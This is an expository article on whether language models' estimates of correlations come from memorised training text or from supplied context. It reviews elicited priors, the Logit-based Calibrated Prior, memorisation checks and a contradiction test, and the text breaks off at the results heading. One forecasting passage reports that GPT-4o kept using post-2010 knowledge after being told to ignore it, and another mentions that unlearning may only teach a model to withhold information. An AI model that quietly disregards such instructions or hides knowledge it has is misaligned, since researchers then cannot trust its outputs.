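# Do a language model's estimates of how variables are related come from memory or from the context it is given?

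## Asking a language model how two variables are related

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developers use a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust billions of internal numbers, the weights, until the model predicts well. The model can then answer questions about chemistry, housing or cricket without looking anything up, because its weights retain information from that text. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model learns during training and stores in its weights.

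A model can also draw on the prompt, the text that a user gives it along with the question. The prompt may contain supplied context, such as a description of a data set, a news article, a few rows of figures, or an account of a fictional country. This context can contradict what the model learned in training, and Augenstein notes that models often ignore it when it does.

A user can ask a language model how closely two measured quantities are related. Asked for the correlation between an apartment's size and its monthly rent, a model will return a plausible figure, say 0.7, even without data on any apartments. The figure may come from a pretraining association, a link between size and rent that the model learned from its training text, either as a stated number or as a general tendency for bigger apartments to cost more. It may also depend partly on the prompt, for instance on a remark that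 the listings are for student rooms.

### Correlations and regression coefficients

The number in question is usually Pearson's correlation coefficient, written $r$. It measures how nearly the points of a scatter plot lie on a straight line. A value of 1 means that they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 that they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 that there is no linear relationship at all. For paired values $x_i$ and $y_i$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

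$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

For example, five apartments of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 square metres might rent for 300, 350, 500, 450 and 650 euros. The average size is 40 square metres and the average rent is 450 euros. If we multiply each apartment's deviation from the average size by its deviation from the average rent, the products add up to 8,000. The squared deviations add up to 1,000 for size and 75,000 for rent, and the square root of the product of these two sums is about 8,660. The correlation $r$ is therefore 8,000 divided by 8,660, or 0.92. It would be the same in square feet and dollars. It doesn't measure how much the rent rises with each extra square metre. The slope of the best-fitting line measures that, and here it is 8 euros per square metre. The correlation could be the same with a slope of 80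 euros.

A regression coefficient answers a different question. A regression predicts an outcome from several variables at once, and each coefficient gives the change in the outcome that goes with a change in one variable while the others stay fixed. Suppose that rent correlates at 0.8 with floor area and at 0.7 with the number of rooms, and that floor area and rooms correlate at 0.9 with each other. When all three variables are on a common scale (each with a standard deviation of 1), the coefficient for rooms is

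$$\beta_{\text{rooms}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.8 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx -0.11.$$

Across the whole market, apartments with more rooms tend to have higher rent, but among apartments of equal area, those with an extra room tend to have slightly lower rent. A positive estimate and a negative estimate of the relationship can therefore both be correct.

Language models asked for regression coefficients tend to give answers that follow each variable's effect taken alone. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) found this with models from Anthropic and Google. On a data set of California house prices, the mismatch accounted for 97% of the squared distance between the models' answers and the coefficients fitted to the full data. Neither rewording the prompt nor converting the answers algebraically fixed it. However, the same answers were fairly good as rough estimates of one-variable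 relationships. It therefore seems fairer to ask a model for a plain correlation, and most of the experiments on memory and context concern correlations.

### What the numbers are for

A language model's guess at a correlation is useful when there are too many correlations for a person to read, or too few data to compute a reliable one. With enough data at hand, computing a correlation takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require a language model.

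Software can now compute correlations in bulk. Nexus, a system for exploring urban data, computed 40,538 from the city of Chicago's public records. Most such results are uninteresting, such as the correlation between the number of visitors to a library and the number of books it lends. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (Gong and Castro Fernandez, 2025) proposes using a language model as a filter. A correlation that matches the model's guess is probably common knowledge, but an expert might want to look at one that is far from any value to which the model assigned a high probability.

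The opposite problem, too little data, is an old one in statistics. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an analyst believes about a quantity before seeing the data, and revise it as data arrive. The prior hardly matters when there are thousands of observations, but it can matter a lot when there are only twenty. Getting a good prior from human experts takes time, money and some training in probability. Here, an elicited prior means one that an analyst gets by questioning a language model instead of experts.

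In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked a language model to state a mean and a standard deviation for the coefficient of each variable in a linear model. They repeated the request under 100 rewordings of the task and combined the answers into one prior distribution. A study of people living with dementia motivated the work. Sensors in the home recorded activity continuously, but a clinician had to confirm each urinary tract infection from a urine sample. The labelled data covered 371 days from 78 people. With the elicited prior, the predictive model reached its peak accuracy 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior.

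Later tests have had more mixed results. Zou and Liu compared elicited priors with the strongest conventional alternative on 18 data sets chosen by a fixed rule, giving each method only 20 observations. The elicited priors improved predictions on six data sets, by 1.7 to 7.4%, and made them worse on four, by 8.8 to 57%. They made little difference on the other eight.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, had five language models predict outcomes in 20 scientific data sets directly from variable names and a few example rows, without a regression. With only the names, the models did worse in the median than always predicting the average. With five example rows, they explained more of the variation than the best conventional machine-learning methods on 19 of the 20 data sets, and with 100 rows the two groups performed about equally well. A model's knowledge of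 named variables seems to help about as much as a handful of observations would, which is useful at the start of a study but soon matters less as data accumulate.

### Predicting correlations from column names

Asking language models about correlations started in database engineering. To choose a good order for combining tables when it answers a query, a database system needs to estimate how large the intermediate results will be. Standard estimates assume that columns are unrelated. That assumption is badly wrong for a table of cars with the columns "maker" and "model", since few models belong to more than one maker. Checking every pair of columns for correlations takes a lot of computation in a large database. A person can often guess the correlations from the column names, and Trummer (2021), in *Can Deep Neural Networks Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?*, tested whether a neural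 network could too.

Trummer downloaded 3,952 data sets from Kaggle, a website where people share data for analysis, and extracted 119,384 pairs of columns, about half of them numerical. He computed Pearson's coefficient for each numerical pair and labelled the pair correlated if $r$ was statistically significant and either at least 0.9 or at most -0.9, and not correlated otherwise. Some of the links are easy to guess, such as points and wins in an English football table (0.99) or total bedrooms and total rooms in a housing file (0.93). He then trained RoBERTa, a language model that is tiny by present standards, further on 80% of the labelled pairs and had it classify the remaining 20%. He gave it the column names but none of the values.

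The journal version, *Can Large Language Models Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?* (Trummer, 2023), gives exact scores. RoBERTa classified 87% of the pairs correctly, and 95% of those with longer names. Without the extra training, the model labelled every pair as correlated and was right 17% of the time. About 17% of the pairs were therefore correlated, and a program that always answered "uncorrelated" would have been right about 83% of the time. The detailed scores are more informative than the overall accuracy. The trained model found 87% of the correlated pairs, while a simple rule that looked for shared words in the two names found about 1%. Of the pairs that the trained model flagged, 61% were correlated.

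Some of that success came from the model having seen other columns of the same table in training. When Trummer split the pairs by data set, so that no table was used for both training and testing, the share of flagged pairs that were truly correlated fell from 61% to 47%. Overall accuracy fell to 81%, slightly below that of the do-nothing program, although the model still found 85% of the correlated pairs and the do-nothing program, by definition, finds none.

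In the 2021 paper, Trummer observed that a correlation one can predict from column names is of little interest to a data analyst, because it amounts to common sense. For future work, he suggested predicting the value of $r$ instead of a yes or no.

### The Logit-based Calibrated Prior

Gong and Castro Fernandez address both points. They study the correlations that a model fails to predict, and they need more than a single guess to measure that failure. A model could guess 0.5 because it is nearly certain that the value is close to 0.5, or it could default to a moderate value with very little confidence. An observed correlation of 0.1 would be surprising only in the first case. So they construct a full probability distribution over the possible values of $r$, which they call the Logit-based Calibrated Prior.

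The method begins by prompting the model for Pearson's correlation coefficient between two attributes from a table. As context, the short prompt gives the names of the table and the two attributes, along with descriptions of the data set and each attribute, but no data.

The model replies with a number, and the method examines how it produces the text of that number. A language model writes in tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Before writing each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. An ordinary user sees only the token the model picks, but the probabilities also show what else it might have written. For example, if the model has written "0." and gives the digit 3 a probability of 50% and the digit 5 a probability of 30%, it could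 easily have answered either 0.3 or 0.5.

The method uses these token probabilities to assemble every token sequence that forms a valid number between −1 and 1. It assigns each sequence the product of its tokens' probabilities. It then merges sequences with the same numerical value, such as "0.3" and "0.30", and adds their probabilities. A little probability usually goes to strings that aren't valid coefficients, so the method divides the remaining probabilities by their total to make them add up to 1. The result is a list of candidate values $r_1, \dots, r_N$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$.

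Such a list is still unsuitable as a prior. Models favour round numbers, and if all the probability sits on 0.3 and 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.41 has a probability of zero, as if it were impossible. The method therefore replaces each candidate by a Gaussian kernel, a small bell curve centred on the candidate's value, with a height in proportion to its probability. The sum of these curves is smooth. Some of it may spill past −1 or 1, where no correlation can lie, so the method cuts the curve off at both ends and rescales the rest. For $r$ between −1 and 1 the resulting density is

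$$f(r) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \, \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-r_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the kernels and $Z$ is the share of the untruncated curve that lies inside the permitted range. The width has a large influence on how confident the prior looks, which makes its choice a matter of calibration.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the model assigns a total probability of 0.90 to four numerical strings and the remaining 0.10 to text that isn't a number.

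| String | Probability | Value | After merging | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0.3" | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "0.30" | 0.05 | 0.3 | (merged above) | |
| "0.5" | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| "-0.2" | 0.18 | −0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Three candidate values remain. With a kernel width of 0.2, each bell curve has a peak height of about 1.99. An observed correlation of 0.4 lies 0.1 away from both 0.3 and 0.5, where the curves still have a height of 1.76, and 0.6 away from −0.2, where the curve has dropped to 0.02. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 1.76 + 0.3 × 1.76 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 1.41. Almost none of the area under the curves lies outside the range from −1 to 1 ($Z$ is 0.998), so dividing by $Z$ gives a final density of 1.42. For an observed correlation of −0.6, only the curve around −0.2 contributes noticeably, and the density is 0.054.

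Surprise is measured by information content, the negative logarithm of the prior density at the observed value. It is −0.35 for the correlation of 0.4 and 2.92 for the correlation of −0.6. Information content can be negative because a density can exceed 1. A uniform prior from −1 to 1 has a density of 0.5 everywhere, so it gives 0.69 for any observation. In the toy case, 0.4 is therefore less surprising than it would be under a uniform prior, and −0.6 is much more surprising. An analyst with thousands of correlations can sort them by information content and start with the most surprising.

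AutoElicit, the method of Capstick and colleagues, has the model write out its uncertainty as a standard deviation. The Logit-based Calibrated Prior instead calculates the uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its estimate, so it requires access to those probabilities. It can also represent distributions that a mean and standard deviation cannot describe, such as the one with a separate bump at −0.2 in the toy case.

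### The benchmark and its headline results

To find out how good these priors are, Gong and Castro Fernandez assembled 2,096 pairs of real variables with known correlations. They took the pairs from Kaggle and from the Cause-Effect Pairs, a public collection built to test whether a program can tell from data alone which of two variables is the cause. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) documents the collection pair by pair. One pair is the size and monthly rent of 666 rooms and apartments from a Dutch student housing website. Another is national income per head and life expectancy in 194 countries, and a third is daily temperature and snowfall at the Canadian ski resort of Whistler between 1972 and 2009. An educated adult could guess the direction of the relationship in nearly all of these pairs, and could partly guess its strength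 in many.

Gong and Castro Fernandez sampled the benchmark evenly across weak, moderate and strong correlations. Correlations in ordinary tables are not spread so evenly; in Trummer's Kaggle data, low values were more common than high ones. Even sampling keeps near-zero correlations from dominating the averages, but the scores would change on pairs drawn at random, because the sign of a weak correlation is harder to get right than that of a strong one.

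The model was OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It had no special training for the task and was given no rows of data.

Sign accuracy, the share of estimates with the same sign as the true correlation, was 78.8%, or about 1,650 of the 2,096 pairs. Random guessing would get about half right.

The mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and the true correlation, was 0.26. For a true correlation of 0.6, an error of this size would give an estimate of 0.34 or 0.86. As a rough comparison, a program that always answered zero would be off by about 0.5 on average if the true correlations were spread evenly in strength. The model's error is about half that, but its estimates are still much too coarse to replace a calculation on actual data.

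Each prior implies a 95% interval, a range that holds 95% of its probability. If the priors' uncertainty were exactly right, 95% of the true correlations would fall inside their intervals. The actual share, called coverage, was 89.2%. About 226 pairs fell outside their intervals, compared with an expected 105, so the priors are somewhat too confident.

Gong and Castro Fernandez also tested their prior against Trummer's method. They turned the prior into a yes-or-no classifier by checking whether its most probable value exceeded a threshold, and trained RoBERTa on 20% of the benchmark for comparison. The prior gave more balanced predictions at every threshold they tried, with an accuracy of up to 84%, and needed no training examples. RoBERTa also has to be retrained whenever the threshold changes, whereas the prior is a full distribution, so it works with any threshold.

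Their test of the original purpose, finding interesting correlations, is smaller and harder to interpret. Domain experts had marked 15 of the Chicago correlations as worth a hypothesis, including one between the density of bike-share docks and the wealth of a neighbourhood. The test mixed these 15 with 100 others picked at random and ranked all 115 by how surprising they were under the prior. Eight of the top ten were experts' choices, and the average rank of the experts' choices was 21.5, against 58 for a random order. Ranking the strongest correlations first did far worse than chance, giving the experts' choices an average rank of 95.4, so they must have been mostly weak correlations. Ranking the weakest first would have given them an average rank of 20.6, marginally better than the language model's. A preference for weak correlations could therefore account for much of the model's result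 without any knowledge of Chicago. The experiment is consistent with the model recognising common knowledge, but it is weak evidence for it.

### Where the numbers come from

The benchmark scores show that GPT-4o's estimates carry information about real relationships, but not where that information came from. GPT-4o may have seen the benchmark during training. The *Database with cause-effect pairs* is a public web page, with a file for each pair that describes the variables, gives the data's source and identifies the cause. The accompanying paper had been freely available for almost ten years when OpenAI released the model. Kaggle data sets may be even more likely to appear in the training data, because people often write about them online.

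Trummer considered this worry for his own study and thought it minor. He argued that a model's training data may well include text about Kaggle data, but that a correlation has to be computed before anyone can write it down, and to his knowledge nobody had done so on a large scale before his models were trained. This argument is sensible for small models from around 2019 but weaker for later ones, because his benchmark, which gives a coefficient for each pair, has since been available for download. It also addresses only the simplest kind of memory, in which the coefficient itself appeared in the training data. A model that has read many complaints about the rent of large apartments could estimate a correlation of 0.7 between size and rent without having seen the coefficient.

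The estimate could also come from the prompt. Gong and Castro Fernandez give the example of altitude and precipitation, which might correlate at 0.7 in the United States and at 0.6 in Germany. A model that uses the country given in the prompt should give different estimates for the two countries, while a model that relies only on a general association between mountains and rain should give the same estimate for both. This difference is hard to see on a benchmark of real data, because the descriptions in the prompt nearly always agree with what the training text would suggest.

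Gong and Castro Fernandez nevertheless conclude in their abstract that the prior extends to correlations the model did not see in pretraining, and they credit this to "context-sensitive reasoning rather than memorization". Their evidence is a separate experiment in which an invented context reverses a familiar relationship. The 78.8%, 0.26 and 89.2% results do not establish the claim, because a model that had stored a rough coefficient for every familiar pair of variables could have produced all three.

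## What counts as recall and what counts as reasoning

An estimate can have at least five sources, one of which involves both memory and reasoning, so the choice between reasoning and memorisation is too narrow. Gong and Castro Fernandez give the correlation between daily temperature and ice cream sales as an example of an unsurprising result, and the same example can illustrate all five sources.

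### Five sources of an estimate

Suppose a user asks for this correlation and the model answers 0.7. The model may be repeating a number from its training text, such as a correlation of 0.7 reported for one kiosk's sales in a statistics exercise. This is number recall, and the model would have answered 0.4 if the exercise had reported 0.4.

In association recall, a model bases its estimate on how texts link the names of two variables, so it doesn't need a published coefficient. For example, many texts describe hot weather and ice cream sales as rising together. A model can learn this link between the names and turn it into a fairly high positive number. The estimate would change if those texts had linked the names differently, even if everything else the model had read about heat, appetite and freezers stayed the same. Number recall and association recall both depend on a pretraining association.

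A model may instead infer a relationship from a mechanism it remembers. It has learned that people want cold food in hot weather and that ice cream is cold, so it concludes that ice cream sales rise with temperature. It may slightly lower its estimate of how strong the relationship is because weekends and rain also affect sales. The facts come from memory, but the conclusion need not have appeared anywhere in the training text. The same steps would work for a frozen drink introduced last week.

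Context inference uses a fact from the prompt to work out a relationship. Suppose the prompt describes a country where kiosks have no freezers and can sell ice cream only while the air is cold enough to keep it solid. They have nothing to sell on warm days, so the correlation between temperature and sales should be negative. The model still needs to remember that ice cream melts, but this differs from a remembered mechanism because the fact that decides the sign comes from the prompt.

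A model can reach the same negative answer by following cues, which takes much less reasoning. If the prompt includes a remark that things in this country work the other way round, the model can change the sign of its usual answer, even if freezers are never mentioned. A cue can be as faint as the word "imagine". In the prompt that Gong and Castro Fernandez use for invented settings, the statement that the context "may differ from Earth" is itself a mild cue.

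The same model can use different sources for different questions. It might recall a number for an ordinary city but infer one from the context for the country without freezers. An experiment can therefore show where a particular set of answers came from, but it can't be used to classify models as ones that recall or ones that reason.

### What each source predicts

How a change in context affects an estimate should depend on which of the five sources the estimate comes from. For example, a prompt could have four versions. In the neutral version, the model is told only that a table lists daily temperature and ice cream sales at a city's kiosks. The other three each add one detail: the kiosks are green (irrelevant), they stand on a beach that people visit only in hot weather (supporting), or they have no freezers (reversing).

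| Source of the estimate | Neutral | Irrelevant | Supporting | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number recall | The stored figure, say 0.7 | Same figure | Same figure | Same figure |
| Association recall | Positive | No change | No change | Still positive |
| Remembered mechanism | Positive | No change | No change | Still positive |
| Context inference | Nothing to infer from, so the model falls back on one of the sources above | Same as neutral | More strongly positive | Negative |
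| Cue following | The usual positive estimate | No change, unless the text contains a cue such as "unlike on Earth" | No change, unless the text contains a cue | Negative with a cue, positive without one |

The supporting context is a weak test because it might raise the estimate from 0.7 to 0.8, a change that is hard to interpret when the typical error is 0.26. The reversing context is more useful because it should change the estimate's sign, which is the idea behind the contextual contradiction test. But if the reversing context also contains a cue, context inference and cue following both predict a negative estimate. One way to separate them is to put the cue in an irrelevant statement, such as "unlike on Earth, the kiosks here are green". A model that follows cues may then reverse its estimate, while one that uses the content should keep it the same.

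The four contexts can't distinguish number recall, association recall and remembered mechanism from one another, because all three would produce a positive answer in all four. Researchers need other controls to tell them apart, such as replacing the names with neutral labels, as Ma and colleagues did, or using data that appeared after training. A negative answer in the country without freezers also doesn't show how the model arrived at 0.7 for the ordinary city.

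### Why accuracy does not separate them

An ordinary benchmark corresponds to the neutral column. If the kiosks' real figures give a correlation of 0.8 and the model answers 0.7, the sign is right and the error is 0.1, whatever the source of the answer. Adding pairs makes the average more precise but doesn't help identify that source.

An inexact answer can still come from memory. For example, a model could recall 0.7 from an exercise about one city and give it for a rainy town where the correlation is 0.4. An exact match isn't conclusive evidence of recall, because some answers will match to one decimal place by luck. Models tend to give round numbers, and there are only 21 possible answers between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1.

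### The argument from forecasting

Economists face a similar problem when they test language models on the past. They might show a model a news story from 2007 and ask what will happen to house prices, although the model's training text includes accounts of the 2008 crash. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that such a test cannot reveal forecasting skill. They distinguish between two answers to a question $Q_t$ asked as of date $t$:

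$$Y^{*}_t = \delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t), \qquad Y_{\text{LLM}} = \delta_{\theta}(Q_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's choice of its highest-scoring answer. The weights $\theta$ come from training on all the text, and $\theta_t$ are the weights the same training would have produced from text available at date $t$. The argument has five steps.

1. A researcher who wants to measure forecasting skill needs $Y^{*}_t$, the answer of a model that never saw the outcome.
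2. The researcher can observe only $Y_{\text{LLM}}$, the answer of a model whose training text covers the outcome.
3. An instruction such as "use only data before 2010" changes the prompt but leaves the weights as they were.
4. Any answer to the restricted question has two possible explanations. The instruction may have worked, in which case the answer equals $Y^{*}_t$. Or it may have failed and later information shaped the answer, in which case $Y^{*}_t$ could be anything.
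5. The answers themselves don't show which explanation is correct.

So $Y^{*}_t$ is not identifiable, because no collection of such answers can determine it. Wrong answers are no more informative than right ones, since a model might give a wrong forecast by imitating what people believed at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend the argument to further training meant to make a model forget, because an outside observer can't tell whether the model has lost the information or learned to withhold it.

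They also show that the problem occurs in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Gong and Castro Fernandez also used. When given only the name of the statistic and a month from before October 2023, when its training data ended, GPT-4o stated the US unemployment rate with an average error of 0.03 percentage points. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter had exceeded 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between then and the end of its training data. It was right for 40% of quarters after its training data ended, but there were only about five of these.

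The argument is valid, but its conclusion is so strong because it rests on no assumptions about how models behave. Under a few ordinary assumptions, a model's answers do provide evidence about whether it is recalling or reasoning. Nobody forecasts growth with 98% accuracy, so the model almost certainly used later data despite being told to ignore it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues draw this inference themselves, and it depends on a judgement about how accurate a real forecast can be.

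Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, add a separate measurement of recall. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked it to answer that the share price went up that day, that it went down, or that it didn't know. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how much the model seems to recall. For the day after Kodak announced a large government loan in July 2020, when its shares soared, the probability of "up" was 0.9999. The average combined probability was well above zero for dates covered by the training data and fell almost to zero immediately afterwards.

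Next, they tested whether the model's forecasts from news headlines were better on the days it seemed to recall, and they were. An increase of one standard deviation in the recall measure made a forecast about 32% more predictive of the next day's return, and the effect disappeared for dates after the training data ended. This result indicates that memory contributed to the forecasts, though a null result would not have ruled that out.

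### How far the argument carries over to correlations

The argument applies to correlations if we replace $\theta_t$ with the weights that training would have produced had no text reported the coefficient. A researcher can't observe that model's answer either, so they can't tell from the answers on an ordinary benchmark whether a model recalled the coefficient or inferred it from a remembered mechanism. Telling the model not to use memorised values wouldn't help.

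The counterfactual is less clear than in forecasting, though. In forecasting, the date marks a clean boundary, because text written before a given day cannot report that day's share price. The link between temperature and ice cream sales has no such date, so what to remove from the training text depends on what one means by memory. Removing every published coefficient would still leave the general association. Removing that as well would leave the facts about heat and appetite, and a model without those facts could hardly be expected to answer.

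Some checks designed for forecasting miss remembered correlations. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether economic news would strengthen or weaken a currency, and tested for memorisation by having the model guess the year of each news item. When GPT-4o named a year, it was right 5.7% of the time on average, compared with about 3.4% for random guesses among 29 years. The paper counts this as evidence against memorisation. But a model could have learned that a certain kind of news tends to precede a stronger currency without remembering the date of any example. The paper lists a memorised correlation between economic variables and later returns as a separate possibility, which seems right.

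Number recall is less likely for most correlations than for official statistics. Thousands of web pages repeat the unemployment rate for a given month, but someone has to compute a correlation before anyone can publish it, as Trummer noted.

The argument's central premise doesn't apply to a newly invented country, because no training text can have reported a correlation from it, so a correct negative answer there can't be recall of a number. The model could still be following cues, and its answer has no bearing on how it answers questions about real places.

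Whether recall is a defect also depends on the purpose. An analyst who wants to filter out common knowledge can use a model that only recalls it. Recall is a problem when someone claims, as Gong and Castro Fernandez do, that the method extends to relationships that were not in the model's training data.

### Looking for memorised text directly

Researchers have also looked for memorisation itself, by examining the training text or by testing whether a model can reproduce it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers appeared in the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text, and tested models trained on it. Their reasoning was that a model that can multiply should do as well with 23 as with 24, however often each number appears in the training text. For each task they calculated

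$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most frequent 10\%} - \text{accuracy on the least frequent 10\%}.$$

GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, got 36% of the multiplications right overall when given two worked examples in the prompt. The gap $\Delta$ was 78 percentage points, or 90 points when based on how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. Models of that size are now obsolete, and current models multiply such numbers easily, but the method could be applied to any kind of question.

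For correlations, one would count how often two variables, such as "temperature" and "ice cream sales", appear close together in the training text and check whether estimates are better for frequent pairs. This requires access to the training text, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-4o. The result would also be ambiguous, because text that often mentions two variables together is likely to explain how they are connected, so estimates based on a remembered mechanism would also be better for frequent pairs. Frequently discussed relationships may also be stronger, which makes their sign easier to get right. A low count wouldn't mean the model had little to remember, since even the "rare" numbers in the study occurred millions of times.

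A different check for memorisation needs only the test passage and the model's probabilities. It compares the passage's perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the passage a higher probability, with how much the compression program zlib can shrink it. Zlib has no knowledge of language and compresses text by exploiting repetition. If a passage has low perplexity but zlib can hardly compress it, the model has probably memorised it. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used this check for BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. In each pair, one abstract was genuine and the other had an altered result. The models picked the genuine one 81.4% of the time on average, and human experts 63.4%.

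The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in any large training set, showed signs of memorisation, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, the training data of some of the models were public, so Luo and colleagues could check the measure on passages they knew those models had been trained on. The scores for these passages overlapped heavily with the scores for passages outside the training data. The measure can evidently detect a famous speech but may well miss a scientific abstract that appeared once or twice. Luo and colleagues suspect that models store such articles as general patterns, which for a correlation would mean association recall or a remembered mechanism. Correlations pose a further difficulty because a coefficient is only a few characters long, and there may be no particular passage to test.

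The simplest test of recall is to ask the model to recite the material. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this with 37 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their main experiment used a workplace survey completed by 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave each model profiles of real respondents, had it answer the questionnaire as those people, and scored how closely its answers matched the statistical patterns in the human data. To test recall, they asked for the wording of a question by its number, or showed one question and asked for the next.

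The model with the highest recall reproduced only 4.7% of the questions more or less word for word, and 22 models reproduced none. These low rates make it unlikely that the models relied on the Lithuanian wording. The rank correlation between recall and the main score was −0.04, but this adds little evidence because recall was too rare to explain much of the difference in scores.

The probe doesn't rule out that a model has seen paraphrases of the questions, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge. One model, while trying to recall the Lithuanian questions, wrote out English ones that resembled the original version of the questionnaire. More importantly, the probe tests memory of the questions, not of how the answers are related. A model that has read that engaged employees perform better could produce the right pattern without having seen any version of the questionnaire.

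Their other results suggest that something like this happened. In the human data, a positive attitude to change went with higher engagement, which went with better performance, and the indirect effect was 0.16. Nearly all the models got the direction right, but their median effect was 0.42. The models as a group also showed significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data had none. A model that had memorised the published result should have come closer to 0.16, whereas one relying on a general belief that good things go together at work would be expected to get the sign right but exaggerate the effect.

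To test whether a model recalls correlations, one could give it the names of a data set and its columns, without descriptions, and ask for the published coefficient. Gong and Castro Fernandez don't report such a test. At best, it would detect recall of the number, and a model could still produce a plausible figure from the column names alone.

### Is there an accurate memory to recall?

Memory can explain good estimates only if it is accurate enough. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can accurately report how common things are in different groups of the US population, such as the share of 16-year-olds who have ever used marijuana. They took the true figures from ten large public data sets and scored models from 0, for crude guessing, to 100, for answers statistically indistinguishable from those figures.

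The best open models averaged 22 when a question specified one characteristic, such as age, and 17 when it specified two to five. They did better where the exact tables were online. Three of the four data sets with the best results were federal statistics on arrests, occupations and degrees, whose websites publish these figures. The models seem to be recalling numbers here, but only for statistics that are easy to find.

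A baseline that gave every group the population average scored 46 on the harder questions. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, did better than the open models but didn't beat this baseline. Plečko and colleagues conclude that language models lack knowledge of real-world distributions.

That conclusion is too strong for correlations, because the score combines errors in the overall level with errors in the difference between groups. Suppose that 30% of one age group and 50% of another have tried a drug. A model that answers 45% and 65% has the difference right, but each answer is 15 points off. The baseline answers 40% for both groups, so it is 10 points off on each and scores better without any information about the relationship. A correlation depends on the difference, not the overall level, so a model could do badly on this benchmark and still estimate correlations well.

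The models' low scores were also partly due to how the researchers asked the question. In the main experiment, a model answered yes or no about a single person, and the researchers used the probabilities of the two words as its estimate for the group. When they asked for the percentage directly, scores on the harder questions rose from 17 to 33 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 13 to 33 for Google's Gemma 3.

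Another of their experiments bears on whether a model can learn a correlation from raw data in its training text. They generated 2,500 short stories about individuals whose age, education and drug use followed the real distribution, and trained two small models on them. The models hardly improved on the yes-or-no questions. When asked for percentages, they improved on some questions involving one characteristic but on none involving several. Training on stories about many individuals apparently didn't teach these models much about the group. If larger models are similar, a model trained on a Kaggle table wouldn't necessarily know the correlation between the table's columns. This evidence is limited, since pretraining uses vastly more text than 2,500 stories.

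*Population Fidelity* (2026) separates levels from differences more clearly. It compared models with a baseline that gave every subgroup the survey's average answer. The models beat the baseline on accuracy in only seven of 164 combinations, but they beat it in 134 on structure, the pattern of differences among subgroups. The baseline is easy to beat on structure because it has no differences among subgroups and therefore scores zero.

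*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives a better idea of how much current models know about direction. It tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between a group's figure and the national figure in new opinion surveys. The models predicted no difference in 14 to 20% of cases. When they did predict a difference, they got its direction right 87 to 88% of the time. Since the surveys were new, the models probably relied more on general knowledge of the groups than on published tables, although results from earlier surveys may have helped.

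Except for widely published statistics, models seem to remember the direction of relationships much better than exact figures. For most correlations, a model's estimate more plausibly comes from association recall or remembered mechanisms than from number recall. A search for memorised text would not detect either of those first two sources.

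## Reversing a known relationship in an invented context

Gong and Castro Fernandez designed the contextual contradiction test to find out whether GPT-4o's estimates of correlations come from context or from memory. The model estimates a familiar correlation, then estimates it again for an invented world in which the correlation should have the opposite sign. The model's weights are the same both times, so if its estimates consistently change sign, the prompt must have caused the change.

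### How the test works

The test uses the Cause-Effect Pairs, the public collection that includes apartment sizes and rents. Gong and Castro Fernandez selected 84 pairs for which GPT-4o had already predicted the correct sign, then had a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a new context for each pair. They gave Gemini the names and descriptions of the two variables and the actual correlation, and told it to invent a setting that reverses the relationship, in two or three sentences and without explicitly mentioning the correlation. Their instructions included the example that people with more education tend to earn more on Earth, but would tend to earn less in a world where education makes people less capable.

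The researchers read all 84 contexts to check that each reversal made sense and that no context stated the answer outright with a phrase such as "therefore there should be a negative correlation".

The researchers then gave GPT-4o each context with the variables' names and descriptions, and asked it to predict the correlation. In the prompt, they called the context hypothetical, added that it "may differ from Earth", and told the model to use the scenario in its reasoning. GPT-4o had to give a coefficient, then an explanation. The researchers derived a new prior for each pair from these replies.

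An invented world has no data, so there is no true correlation to compare with the estimate. The researchers instead used the real correlation with its sign reversed, which is reasonable for the direction of the relationship but arbitrary for its strength.

### The results

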